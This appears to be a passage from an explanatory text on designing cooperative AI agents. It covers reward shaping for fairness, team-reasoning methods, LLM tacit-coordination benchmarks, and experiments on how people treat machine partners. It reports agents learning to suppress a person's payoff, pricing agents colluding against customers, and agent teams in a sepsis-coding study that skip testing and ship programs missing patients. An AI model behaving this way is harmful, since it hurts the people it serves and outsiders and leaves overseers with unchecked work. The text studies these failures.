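Waiting until the end of the game to compare payoffs doesn't work well either. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the fairness penalty, the penalty stopped helping because the agents could no longer connect it with the action that caused it. Wei and colleagues avoid the mismatch by comparing totals of future rewards, but these totals also include the effects of many events that the agent had nothing to do with, which makes the reward noisy and learning slow.

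Noise of this kind can also produce idle agents. If every agent receives the group's total reward, an agent is rewarded for its partners' work whether or not it contributes, and the more partners it has, the harder it is to detect the effect of its own actions. It may then learn to do nothing, which researchers call the lazy agent problem. The designer can test for this by making the agent stand still for a few games. If the group earns as much as before, the agent wasn't contributing. Counting only one kind of work can mislead, since the agents in Cleanup that never cleaned the river were gathering apples.

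Selfish partners can exploit a generous agent, especially if they are learning too. In the laboratory, a selfish colleague soon learns to go home while an agent that weights both payoffs equally goes on tidying. The agent's material payoff falls from 3 to 0, but its utility falls only from 3 to 2, so a designer who monitors only utility may miss the problem. Hughes and colleagues found that their agents that were averse to being ahead were "quite exploitable" and cooperated successfully only when the whole group shared that aversion.

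The same generosity has the opposite effect in the Stag Hunt, where cooperating is the best choice for anyone with a reliable partner. A designer therefore needs to know whether a partner could gain by letting the agent cooperate alone. If so, the reward needs a reciprocity term that removes the agent's concern for a partner who keeps defecting, and training should include selfish partners. Peysakhovich and Lerer add that even in a Stag Hunt, an agent does better to be selfish if its partner cannot adapt.

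Most of these experiments also give the agent information that it would lack in an office or a home: the payoff of every other agent. People don't announce their payoffs, and privacy may prevent an agent from collecting them. If the agent uses estimates instead, its reward can rise while the people around it become less satisfied. If people correct the agent, complain or refuse more often while its reward rises, that is a warning that the estimates are wrong.

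Alkoby, Rath and Stone (2018), in *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork*, propose asking people for simpler information. A human teammate signals how effective an action was and gives a separate signal if it was unacceptable. The agent learns to predict both signals, then takes the most effective action that it expects people to accept. The test game is a shared version of Tetris in which each player likes some colour combinations and dislikes others. A team might forbid any move that makes a teammate worse off, or only moves that make the whole team worse off. The agent doesn't need to know anyone's payoff, but the method assumes that teammates agree about what is acceptable and that an acceptable action is always available.

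The worst failure is that of the inequity-averse laboratory robot whose own payoff was always zero. For such a machine, whenever the person it works with has a positive payoff mⱼ, Fehr and Schmidt's formula reduces to

uᵢ = 0 − α × (mⱼ − 0) = −α × mⱼ

Every point the person gains now reduces the machine's reward by α. A learning agent will find and repeat any action that keeps the person's payoff down, even though nobody intended this. The rewards for the laboratory robot with α = 1/2 are as follows.

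| Outcome | Researcher's payoff | Robot's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both tidy | 3 | −1.5 |
| Only the researcher tidies | 0 | 0 |
| Only the robot tidies | 4 | −2 |
| Neither tidies | 1 | −0.5 |

The robot gets its highest reward from the outcome that is worst for the researcher. Tidying lowers the robot's reward by 1.5 whatever the researcher does, so it learns to leave the mess. With the α of 5 and β of 0.05 from the apple games, such a robot would be penalized less when a person loses 50 points (a penalty of 2.5) than when a person gains one (a penalty of 5).

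Hughes and colleagues simulated two agents in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer agent had a button that removed the richer agent's remaining apples. Pressing it gave the poorer agent no apples, and selfish agents ignored it, but agents whose utility fell when they were behind learned to press it.

A designer can fix this by entering the payoff of the person the machine serves, or by setting α to 0 and giving the other person's payoff a positive weight. The combined utility of Wei and colleagues also avoids the fault if ρ is above 0. With their settings for Cleanup, a machine that always gets zero has a utility of about a sixth of the person's payoff, so helping the person still raises its utility. A designer can catch the fault before training by letting the machine act at random and checking whether its reward falls when the person's payoff rises.

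## Building agents that reason as team members

Training on fairness or altruism gives an agent no reason to prefer Hi in Hi-Lo. A designer can instead build team reasoning into the agent. Four kinds of program do this, and they differ mainly in how the agent finds the best joint plan.

| Approach | How the agent finds the joint plan | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Planning for the group | Searches for the best plan for everyone | A model of the task and a ranking of plans that its partner shares |
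| Optimistic learning | Tries actions and records the best result of each | Practice, and a reward that all the agents share |
| Inferring a shared plan | Watches the others and works out which plan fits | A view of everyone's actions and a list of possible plans |
| Virtual bargaining | Simulates what the parties would agree on if they could talk | A good idea of what everyone knows and wants |

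### Planning for the group

Raimo Tuomela distinguished acting in the I-mode, on one's own goals and intentions, from acting in the we-mode, as a member of a group with goals of its own. Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Planning in the we-mode*, apply the idea to planning. A planner may choose an action that isn't the best one available now because it belongs to a good long-term plan, much as a team reasoner chooses an action because it belongs to a good joint plan. We-mode planning combines the two:

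1. Find the plan for the whole group that best achieves the shared goal.
2. Derive one's own part from it.
3. Carry out that part while watching the others, adjusting to changes and helping where necessary.

Suppose a robot and a researcher want to tidy the laboratory as quickly as possible. The researcher is standing on the left and the robot on the right. If each tidies the nearer half, they finish in 10 minutes. If each crosses to the farther half, they need 14 minutes, and if both start on the same half, they get in each other's way and need 20. A robot that reasons about what it should do to help the team can't settle on a half, because the best choice is whichever half the researcher doesn't take. A we-mode planner compares plans that cover both of them, picks the one that takes 10 minutes, and so starts on the right. In many other planning programs, each agent makes its own plan, and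 the agents then negotiate to remove conflicts.

The method has three conditions. The partners need a shared goal, or there is nothing to plan for. They need to evaluate plans the same way, because a researcher who wants to avoid the dusty shelves on the left may have a different best plan from a robot that judges plans by how long they take. They also need to see each other's actions, so each can notice when the other departs from the plan. If two plans tie for best, the robot can ask which one the researcher prefers, or begin one and let the researcher see which it has chosen.

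The robot can't control what the researcher does, so it has to treat its plan as a prediction. If the researcher walks to the right, the robot should look for the best plan that starts with that move, which now sends the robot to the left. It should also revise its estimate of what the researcher cares about. If, halfway through, the robot finds a better plan that would change the researcher's part, it should tell the researcher before switching.

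Favier, Shekhar and Alami (2022), in *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks*, start from the same difficulty but have the robot emulate and predict the person's decisions. This is safer than we-mode planning when the robot knows its partner's habits. A we-mode planner can choose a plan even with an unfamiliar partner, but how well this works depends on whether the partner ranks plans in the same way. Supporters of we-mode planning expect people to find robots that use it familiar and predictable, which is plausible if people reason as teams themselves but needs testing.

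### Optimistic learning

A planner needs to know in advance what each joint plan will achieve. *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Lauer and Riedmiller, 2000) shows how agents can instead learn their parts by trial and error, without observing one another's actions. The method is for fully cooperative tasks, in which all agents receive the same reward. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Buşoniu, Babuška and De Schutter) distinguishes these from competitive and mixed tasks. Play within a single robot soccer team is an example of a cooperative task since, as Riedmiller et al. point out, the players share a goal but each makes its own tactical decisions.

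An ordinary learner moves its estimate of an action towards every new reward. An action that needs the partner's help therefore loses value whenever the partner does something else. An optimistic learner raises its estimates but never lowers them:

Q(a) ← max(Q(a), r)

In a task with several steps, the new reward also includes the discounted value of the best next action:

Q(s, a) ← max(Q(s, a), r + d × max Q(s′, a′))

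The table shows both kinds of learner over the same five rounds of Hi-Lo. All estimates start at 0, and the ordinary learner corrects its estimates by half the difference each time (η = 1/2).

| Round | Agent, partner | Reward | Ordinary: Hi | Ordinary: Lo | Optimistic: Hi | Optimistic: Lo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lo, Lo | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Hi, Lo | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Hi, Hi | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
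| 4 | Hi, Lo | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | Hi, Lo | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

After round 5, the ordinary learner prefers Lo, while the optimistic learner still prefers Hi. If the partner also learns optimistically, both settle on Hi after they happen to choose it together just once.

Once the agents have tried every combination of actions, Q(a) is the best result the team can get when the agent chooses a, which is 2 for Hi and 1 for Lo. This is the quantity V in Duijf's participatory motivation. An optimistic learner therefore makes the same choices as a participatory agent with γ = 0, which gives no separate weight to its own material payoff. Duijf's theorem about uniquely best plans applies to both.

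The rule fails when rewards are random. Suppose (Lo, Lo) usually pays 1 but pays 3 one time in ten. Its average is 1.2, well below the 2 that (Hi, Hi) pays, but an optimistic learner that has once received 3 will choose Lo from then on. It can't tell a lucky draw from a good choice by its partner. An unreliable partner causes the same problem. In Aumann's Stag Hunt, an agent that learns from the pair's total and has once received 18 keeps hunting the stag, even if its partner never joins in again.

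A common compromise is to raise estimates quickly and lower them slowly. If the learner moves its estimate half of the way up to a higher reward but only a tenth of the way down to a lower one, its estimate for Lo averages about 1.7 in this example when the partner also chooses Lo. Its estimate for Hi averages about 1.9 when the partner chooses Hi four times in five, so it prefers Hi again. But the right rates depend on how random the rewards are and how reliable the partner is, which the designer may not know.

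The rule also fails when several joint plans are equally good. Suppose two robots get a reward of 2 if they go through the same door and nothing if they choose different doors. Each robot soon values both doors at 2. One may then always go left and the other always right, earning nothing, because their estimates never fall. In Lauer and Riedmiller's remedy, an agent changes its preferred action only when a reward beats the best one so far. If the robots first match by both going left, they receive 2 and both adopt the left door. A later 2 from the right door is no improvement, so neither switches.

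This works because the robots follow the same rule and receive the same rewards at the same moments. A person who joins them does not follow that rule and has not shared their history. Optimistic learning therefore suits teams of programs that train together better than it suits an agent that has to work with strangers.

### Inferring a shared plan

An agent can also find the joint plan by watching what its partner does. In 2016, Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues built a model that does this in games where two players move around a grid towards their goals and can block each other. The program models cooperation by planning as if a single agent controlled both players and then taking its own part from that plan. It models competition by planning a best reply to a self-interested opponent. It then compares the partner's actual moves with both and uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for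 revising probabilities given new evidence, to judge whether the partner is cooperating.

The same method can estimate ω for a particular partner. Suppose a robot in the Stag Hunt begins with a probability of 1/2 that its partner is reasoning as a team member. A team member walks towards the stag's side of the forest 90 per cent of the time, and an individual reasoner does so 30 per cent of the time. If the partner walks that way, the probability becomes

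(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

A second such step raises it to 0.9, above the 3/4 that a team reasoner needs to hunt the stag. In Butler's experiments, payoffs alone poorly predicted the share of team choices, so this method is a more promising source for the number, but it relies on the designer's figures for how each type of partner behaves.

Ning Tang, Stephanie Stacy, Tao Gao and colleagues use what they call an "imagined we". Each agent imagines a single mind that controls the whole group and infers what that mind intends from what all the members, including itself, have done so far. No such mind exists, but the agents' actions converge if they all imagine it in the same way.

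Inferring the group's target from its members' movements can resolve ties that plain team reasoning cannot. Suppose three hunters must all chase the same stag, but there are two equally good ones, A and B. Each hunter starts out thinking that the group is equally likely to be after either stag and sets off at random, two towards A and one towards B. If they assume that a hunter moves towards the group's target 80 per cent of the time, these steps have a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 if the target is A and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 if it is B. All three hunters now consider A four times as likely as B. The one who set off towards B will therefore probably turn round, which makes A more likely still.

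Unlike Lauer and Riedmiller's remedy, this approach doesn't require training together and could work with a person who simply follows the majority. However, the agent has to see everyone's movements and compute a joint plan for every possible goal, which takes a lot of computation as the group grows. An agent that assumes everyone belongs to the "we" will also mistake a bystander's walk across the field for evidence that the group is going after a particular stag.

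### Virtual bargaining

Jennifer Misyak, Nick Chater and colleagues developed the theory of virtual bargaining. As a procedure, it has four steps:

1. Identify what both parties know, and know that the other knows.
2. Simulate a negotiation that uses only this common knowledge.
3. If the result is obvious, treat it as the agreement.
4. Do one's own part in it.

In the second step, a group planner uses the team's own ranking, whereas a bargainer considers what each party wants and would accept. The theory can therefore cover conflicts of interest if both parties would predict the same compromise.

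*How could we make a social robot?* (Chater, 2023) illustrates this with experiments by Misyak and colleagues. Each of three boxes contains either a banana, which earns both players points, or a scorpion, which loses them points. The sender knows what is in each box and can place a single token on one of them. The receiver then decides which boxes to open. When both know that there is one banana, senders put the token on its box. When both know that there are two bananas and one scorpion, senders typically mark the scorpion's box, and receivers open the other two. The token's meaning reverses even though the players have had no chance to discuss it and get a new anonymous partner every time.

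The reversal depends on common knowledge. Senders reverse the signal much less often when they know that there are two bananas but also know that the receiver doesn't. When both know that the receiver can open only one box, senders usually mark a banana again. A robot that worked out which convention would serve both players best would not fail when the numbers changed, unlike one that had learned "the token marks the good box".

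Chater argues that social robots will need this ability because everyday interaction depends on more agreements than anyone has time to negotiate. Suppose someone at a conference waves to a newly arrived colleague across a crowded room, points to her own name badge and gestures into the crowd. The colleague understands that the registration desk is in that direction. If the room were empty and the desk in plain sight, the same gesture would look like a bossy instruction to register. The two can't settle the meaning by talking either, because talking also depends on agreements about what words and gestures mean.

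Chater acknowledges that there is no general theory of how people reach bargains, and that even the sale of one item is hard to model if neither party knows what it is worth to the other. Both parties also have to simulate the same bargain, so a clever argument that only one of them would think of is useless. A machine can't assume, as people can, that others think much as it does. Alan Bundy and colleagues have written a program that plays the banana game, but that game is much simpler than a conference.

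Gold and Colman object that an imagined bargain gives nobody a reason to act, citing the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's remark that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". A real agreement can create a duty to keep it and a reason to expect the other party to keep it too. A Hi-Lo player may be sure that both players would have agreed on Hi, but still needs a reason to think that the other player will act on an agreement they never made.

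This is a strong objection to virtual bargaining as a theory of what perfectly rational players must do, and Roth raised a similar problem for team reasoning. The objection matters less for a robot, because if experiments show that people act on the bargains they would have struck, the robot has ordinary evidence about what its partner will do and can act on it. The objection should still worry a designer who wants the robot to hold people to such bargains, for example by complaining that someone has not done their "agreed" share of the tidying.

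### How well language models coordinate without talking

Chater doubted that language models make this kind of inference, but his examples came from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues tested more than 20 newer models. They used the matching questions from Bardsley and colleagues' experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham, in which players try to pick the same item from a short list.

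The score is the probability that two randomly chosen players match, multiplied by the number of options. Random choice scores about 1, and perfect coordination on five options scores 5. The Llama and Qwen rows show how well models from the same family matched one another. The last two rows are the human score minus the reported drop.

| Players | Amsterdam | Nottingham |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.85 | 2.18 |
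| Llama models | 2.24 | 2.50 |
| Qwen models | 1.92 | 2.14 |
| Llama models told that both players are from the city | 2.59 | 2.66 |
| Qwen models told that both players are from the city | 2.80 | 2.31 |
| People mixed with GPT-oss-120B | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| The same mixture, with the model told about the city | 1.76 | 1.69 |

The models matched one another about as well as people did, or better. Aharon and colleagues write that people still did better in Nottingham than single families of models, but their table shows Llama ahead of people and Qwen almost level with them. People did clearly better there than a group that combined Llama, Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-oss models.

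The mixtures matter more for an agent that works with people, but their scores overstate how well a person and a model do together. If half of the answers come from people, only half of the random pairs match a person with a model. A quarter are pairs of people, who score 2.18 in Nottingham, and a quarter are pairs of model answers, which should score at least 1. Since the whole mixture scores 1.31, a person and a model can score at most about 1.03, which is about the same as choosing at random.

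The instructions may partly explain this, because they told the model that its partner was another language model. The instructions about the city also said that the partner was a person, and the mixtures then did better, though still not as well as people alone. Models and people also tend to pick different options. When asked to match on a prize, people overwhelmingly chose money, while the models most often chose chocolate. Among five years, many models picked 1979 because it was the only prime number. More reasoning didn't help, and GPT-oss-120B often reasoned at length and then chose the first item on the list.

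The same study has a more encouraging result from a game where two players divide disks on a board. Each player assigns every disk to one of the two players. If they agree, that player gets the disk's value, and if they don't, each loses a fifth of it. Two people earned about 51 points between them, whereas a person and a language model earned about 61. A simple program that assigned each disk to the nearer player did better still, with 66 or 76 points depending on which side it played. The people's choices came from an earlier experiment, so nobody was reacting to the model. Unlike a list of prizes, the board gives both players the same obvious cue, distance. A designer who can't let the agent and its partner talk should therefore try to give them such a cue.

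In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) placed teams of identical models in a long survival game where some tasks require players to act at the same moment or hand over work quickly. On the hardest setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 17.5 per cent of the possible reward for coordinated tasks and GPT-5.4 earned 4.2 per cent, although they were close on ordinary tasks (13.8 and 11.8 per cent). Communication contributed more to coordination than memory or reasoning did. Teams of different models did better than teams of identical models on ordinary tasks, but worse on coordinated ones.

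### When to leave the team frame

All four methods specify how an agent should act as a member of a group, but not whether it should act as one. Gold and Colman argue that instrumental reasoning can't settle that question. Their argument applies to programs too, so the designer has to decide when the agent should stop reasoning as a team member.

The simplest case is a partner who doesn't identify with the group. An agent that tracks ω can leave when its estimate falls too low. Suppose the robot in the Stag Hunt has an estimate of 0.9 when its partner turns towards the hares, which a team member does 10 per cent of the time and an individual reasoner 70 per cent. The estimate drops to 0.56, below the 3/4 the robot needs to keep hunting the stag, so it should go after a hare too. In the prisoner's dilemma, a robot that adds up the payoffs goes on tidying even when ω is 0, so the designer needs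 a separate condition for leaving, such as Sugden's requirement of assurance. An optimistic learner's estimates never fall, so it can't leave unless the designer adds a way to.

A group can also reason well towards an aim that harms outsiders. Suppose two shops' pricing agents earn 3 each by competing and 4 each by keeping prices high, while high prices cost customers a total of 6. High prices raise the agents' combined earnings from 6 to 8, so a team of just the two agents should choose them. If customers count as well, high prices yield only 8 − 6 = 2, compared with 6 from competing, so the agents should compete. Better team reasoning makes the problem worse unless the designer includes outsiders in the team objective or forbids some actions.

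Teams of agents may handle harmful requests less well than a single agent does, even when the team has no harmful aim of its own. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had language models write consulting proposals for ten clients, whose requests ranged from managing factory waste to evading sanctions. Another language model scored the proposals. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams of 11 or 12 agents scored lower on ethics than a single agent. Adding an ethics lead with authority over the team, outside the chain of delegation, raised the score above the single agent's. The gap between teams and single agents was smaller for most of the newer models.

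The same researchers found that agents in a team may each do their own part while none takes responsibility for the overall result. In one task, a manager agent divided among eight coders the work of writing a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

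With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught by the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and at most 5 for two weaker models. Capability doesn't explain the pattern in general, though. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points compared with 12 to 17 for the others.

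Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, people's tendency to leave a problem to others in their group. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients, or try to fix it. Across all five models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team. Controlling for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, which was not statistically significant. This is a correlation, and another Claude model judged the behaviour from the transcripts. The explanation worked less well for the news task, where the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model.

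These coders weren't reasoning as a team in Bacharach's sense. They did their own parts, but they didn't compare joint plans or check the joint result. We-mode planning would have required them to watch and help one another. An agent that has learned only its own part is more dangerous than one that has learned the whole procedure.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies on the sepsis task, and the results suggest how to assign the missing work. Group chat helped some models, but having the coders review one another's code did not close the gap, and neither did telling each coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the score by 26 points on average. A document in which the manager set out the safety requirements raised it by 15 points, apparently by making the coders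 more cautious, and combining the two raised it by 32. A designer should therefore assign one agent in the joint plan to check the whole result, and give that agent the power to act on what it finds.

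## Testing socially rational agents with people

The weights and probabilities in the earlier sections describe how people treat one another. Experiments show that people often treat machines differently, but a designer who builds these values into an agent assumes that people will treat it as they would a person.

### Same expectations, less cooperation

In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus and colleagues tested two explanations for people's reluctance to cooperate with machines. People may defect to protect themselves from a machine they expect to be selfish, or to take advantage of one they expect to cooperate. In the first four experiments, about 1,000 people in the United States each played one game once, for money, with either an anonymous person or an AI agent. The researchers told participants that the agent was under development to reason like people. They made it cooperate as often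 as people had, so the two kinds of partner differed only in how they were described.

In the Trust game, the first player could stop, which left both players with 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player chose between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first player got nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs T, R, P and S were 100, 70, 30 and 0. Chicken had the same payoffs except that mutual defection gave both players nothing and a lone cooperator got 20. In the Stag Hunt, hunting the stag together gave each player 100, hunting it alone gave nothing, and the safe choice always gave 50.

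| Game and role | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected the AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

People expected about as much cooperation from the AI agent as from a person. They cooperated with it significantly less only where they could gain by exploiting a cooperative partner: as second player in the Trust game, in the prisoner's dilemma and in Chicken. The evidence is much stronger for the Trust game than for the other two, where the differences would narrowly miss significance in two-sided tests. The Stag Hunt results also suggest that people weren't simply trying to beat the agent, since few gave up the 50 points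 it takes to finish ahead of a cooperative partner.

In terms of the earlier models, people expected the same of the AI agent as of a human partner but did not give its payoff the same weight. The second player in the Trust game, and either player in the prisoner's dilemma, gives up 30 points by cooperating and brings the partner 70. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile for anyone who gives the partner's payoff a weight w above 0.3. With a human partner, 49 per cent of players cooperated when both chose at once and 75 per cent did so after the partner had trusted them, as a reciprocity term would predict. With the AI agent, the figures were 36 and 34 per cent, so its trust does not seem to have made people more cooperative.

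Another experiment, with 326 people, tested this more directly. The second player could take a safe payoff or hand the decision back to the first player, who could then share equally or take everything. Handing it back was kind, because the second player gained nothing by it even if the first player shared. About 50 first players reached this point with each kind of partner, and 43 per cent shared with a person, compared with 22 per cent with the AI agent. Those who took everything felt less guilty when they took it from the AI.

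People don't seem to treat machines simply as outsiders. According to research that Karpus and colleagues cite, people cooperate less with members of other groups because they expect less cooperation from them, but here people expected about as much cooperation from machines as from humans.

### A different result in Japan

Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated the Trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan. Second players in the Trust game cooperated with a person 66 per cent of the time and with the AI agent 56 per cent. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rates were 41 per cent with a person and 42 per cent with the AI agent. The AI agent's trust therefore did seem to make people in Japan more likely to cooperate with it.

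Participants also rated their feelings about the result from 0 to 6. Japanese players who had exploited the AI agent reported an average guilt of 2.5, about the same as those who had exploited a person. Among American players, the averages were 0.7 for exploiting the AI agent and 1.5 for exploiting a person. Guilt may restrain people in Japan from exploiting machines, but the study shows only a correlation.

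The paper's abstract goes too far in saying that this kind of exploitation is absent in Japan, because the study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting a gap as small as the one observed there. The evidence is stronger that the gap was smaller in Japan than in the United States, but even that difference was statistically significant only in the Trust game. A designer should still measure people's weights separately in each country where the agent will work.

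### When a person receives the machine's earnings

In these experiments, no person benefited from the AI agent's points. In *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans*, von Schenk and colleagues tested whether this matters in an online experiment with 1,198 people. Participants deciding how to split money were willing to share almost twice as much with a machine when they knew another person would receive its earnings as when they weren't told who would receive them. Those who weren't told tended to assume whatever suited them.

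Telling people that an AI agent earns money for an institution may not have the same effect. In four further experiments, Karpus and colleagues told half of the participants that the agent was earning money for the institution it represented, and people still exploited it in the Trust game. In Chicken, they cooperated more than before, but the researchers attribute this partly to greater caution during the COVID-19 pandemic. A robot that tidies on behalf of an absent researcher should therefore say whom it is working for, if its owner agrees. Saying "I'm doing Maria's half" instead of "I'm the cleaning robot" gives the colleague a reason to care about the robot's payoff.

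Social motives also affect how hard people work. In *Rac(g)e Against the Machine?*, Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo found that people performed worse with robots than with other people, although the financial incentives were the same. The difference was largest when the team shared its pay. They attribute that difference to a lack of altruism towards robots and a lack of social pressure from them. When workers were paid for their own output, the main cause was a lack of envy. Both halves of Fehr and Schmidt's formula may therefore be weaker towards a machine.

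### Fair, cooperative and selfish agents

Messages help people cooperate, as they did in Charness's Stag Hunt, and they can also help machines cooperate. In 2018, Jacob Crandall and colleagues presented a learning algorithm that could send and respond to simple signals in repeated games. It cooperated with people about as well as people cooperated with each other. But Karpus and colleagues point out that this worked only while people believed they were playing with a person. In a 2019 study by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, cooperation fell sharply once people knew their partner was a machine.

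Language models can hold a conversation instead of sending fixed signals. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports a prisoner's dilemma experiment with 1,152 students in China. Two cooperators earned 70 points each, and two defectors earned 40 each. If only one player cooperated, the defector earned 80 and the cooperator 10. Each student played ten rounds with a new partner each time, and both players sent two messages before choosing. The partner was either another student or an agent based on GPT-4. The researchers told each agent to be cooperative, selfish or fair. A fair agent cared about both players but put itself first.

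Half of the students knew whether their partners were people or machines. The table gives their results, with 144 students in each row.

| Partner | Students' cooperation, compared with human partners | Rounds with an agreement to cooperate | Agreements broken by the student | Agreements broken by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | – | 75.5% | 45.2% | – |
| Fair agent | 3.8 points lower | 87.5% | 56.8% | 9.6% |
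| Cooperative agent | 16.9 points lower | 81.1% | 68.2% | 0% |
| Selfish agent | 26.5 points lower | 79.7% | 79.2% | 71.7% |

Only with the fair agents did students cooperate at close to the rate they did with people. This was partly because the fair agents reached more agreements, as students still broke their word to them more often than to a person. The difference in cooperation between fair agents and people was not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a true gap of up to 13 points.

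The students who knew they were playing with fair agents were also in a different city, Xi'an, while the other three groups in the table were in Kunming. Participants in one of the two sessions with fair agents had an average age of 25, several years above most of the other sessions. Some of the fair agents' advantage may therefore be due to differences between the participants.

The other half of the students knew only that their partners might be people or machines. In this group, the students paired with people and those paired with fair agents were all in Xi'an, and cooperation was 2.2 points lower with fair agents than with people. The difference between fair and cooperative agents was 4.1 points, which was not statistically significant. The evidence that fair agents can elicit as much cooperation as people is therefore stronger than the evidence that they elicit more than cooperative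 agents.

### Which partners people prefer

People can also respond to a machine by avoiding it. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) studied this with 501 people in a game called Coins. Two players move around a small room collecting coins in two colours. A player earns 1 point for any coin, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The researchers trained selfish agents and agents that aimed for equal payoffs, then made a clumsy version of each by replacing half of its moves with random ones.

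In the first two studies, participants played with all four agents, rated their warmth and competence, and said which they preferred. In the third, 301 people each played one round with a single agent, then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. Each additional point of warmth roughly doubled the odds that a participant would play with the agent again. Warmth and competence ratings together predicted this choice better than the participant's score did.

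People preferred agents that seemed less competent in the first two studies, and competence made no difference to their choice in the third. The effect of competence may depend on what an agent is trying to do. Participants preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the skilful selfish one, probably because it took fewer of their coins.

Some participants wrote that they felt bad about taking coins from the generous agents. This result is compatible with *Algorithm exploitation*, although McKee and colleagues see a conflict. Nobody in Coins played with a person, so participants could have felt some guilt towards an agent, but less than they would have felt towards a person.

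In *Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025), 287 people worked with an agent to catch moving targets, aiming for a high team score. The Ignorant agent planned its own best route and ignored what the participant was chasing. The Omit agent planned in the same way but left alone any target the participant was about to catch. When participants had to choose between two agents they had played with, they chose Ignorant 20 to 23 per cent of the time and Omit 62 to 65 per cent, although the two produced similar team scores.

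People also disliked agents whose scores were far from their own, especially agents that scored more than they did. This looks like inequity aversion with α above β, which seems to contradict the lack of envy towards robots in *Rac(g)e Against the Machine?* The two results may be compatible because Mayer and colleagues paid everyone the same $5 whatever they scored, so participants who fell behind lost no money but contributed less to the team. People may mind having little to do even if they don't mind a robot earning more than they do.

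Performance and preference differ even more clearly in the card game Hanabi. Players see everyone's cards except their own, and can help one another only through a limited number of hints. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, had 241 people play four games with each of two agents and rate each agent's teamwork. Participants earned $1 for each point of their average score, which gave them a reason to want a partner that scored well. Yet the score explained only about 12 per cent of the variation in ratings, and only 4 per cent when an agent that moved at random was excluded.

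Visible blunders seemed to matter more. In 43 per cent of the plays that participants marked as questionable, the agent had played a card that it should have known was unplayable. Siu and colleagues also estimate that discarding a playable card one percentage point more often would lower an agent's rating by 9 points out of 35. That figure is an extrapolation, because every agent except the random one made this mistake less than 1 per cent of the time when tested with other programs.

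### A test procedure

An agent can do well by one of these standards and badly by another, so a designer needs several measures.

| Measure | What to record | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar partners | Results with people the agent has never met | The agent relies on habits that only its training partners share |
| Joint and individual payoffs | Payoffs to the partner and to whoever the agent works for | One side pays for a high total |
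| Sharing of gains | Each side's gain over what it could secure alone, and its share of the work | The partner earns enough but contributes little, or one side would do better alone |
| Willingness to play again | A choice between the same agent, another partner and working alone | People dislike working with an agent that scores well |
| Resistance to exploitation | The agent's payoff with partners who defect or break promises | People like the agent because they can take advantage of it |
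| Disclosure | The same results when people know that the partner is a machine | Cooperation depends on mistaking the agent for a person |

Testing an agent with unfamiliar programs is a poor substitute for testing it with people. The two Hanabi agents that scored best with unfamiliar programs both got low teamwork ratings from people. When the random agent was excluded, agents' scores with unfamiliar programs were not significantly related to their teamwork ratings. The designer should therefore recruit people for the final test whose choices were not used to train the agent.

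The experiment by Wang and colleagues shows why measuring the cooperation rate is not enough. The next table gives estimated average payoffs for rounds with an agreement, based on the experiment's rates of promise-breaking and assuming that the two partners break their promises independently.

| Partner | Student's payoff | Partner's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 51.5 | 51.5 | 103.0 |
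| Fair agent | 71.0 | 38.0 | 109.0 |
| Cooperative agent | 76.8 | 29.1 | 105.9 |
| Selfish agent | 46.3 | 41.0 | 87.3 |

Fair agents have the highest total, but nearly all of the benefit goes to the students. A player who always defects gets at least 40 points, so a fair agent's owner would have been better off with an agent that always defected. The total can also hide how people behave. Karpus and colleagues describe an experiment in which people and a talking robot cooperated more efficiently than people did among themselves, even though people cooperated less with the robot than with each other.

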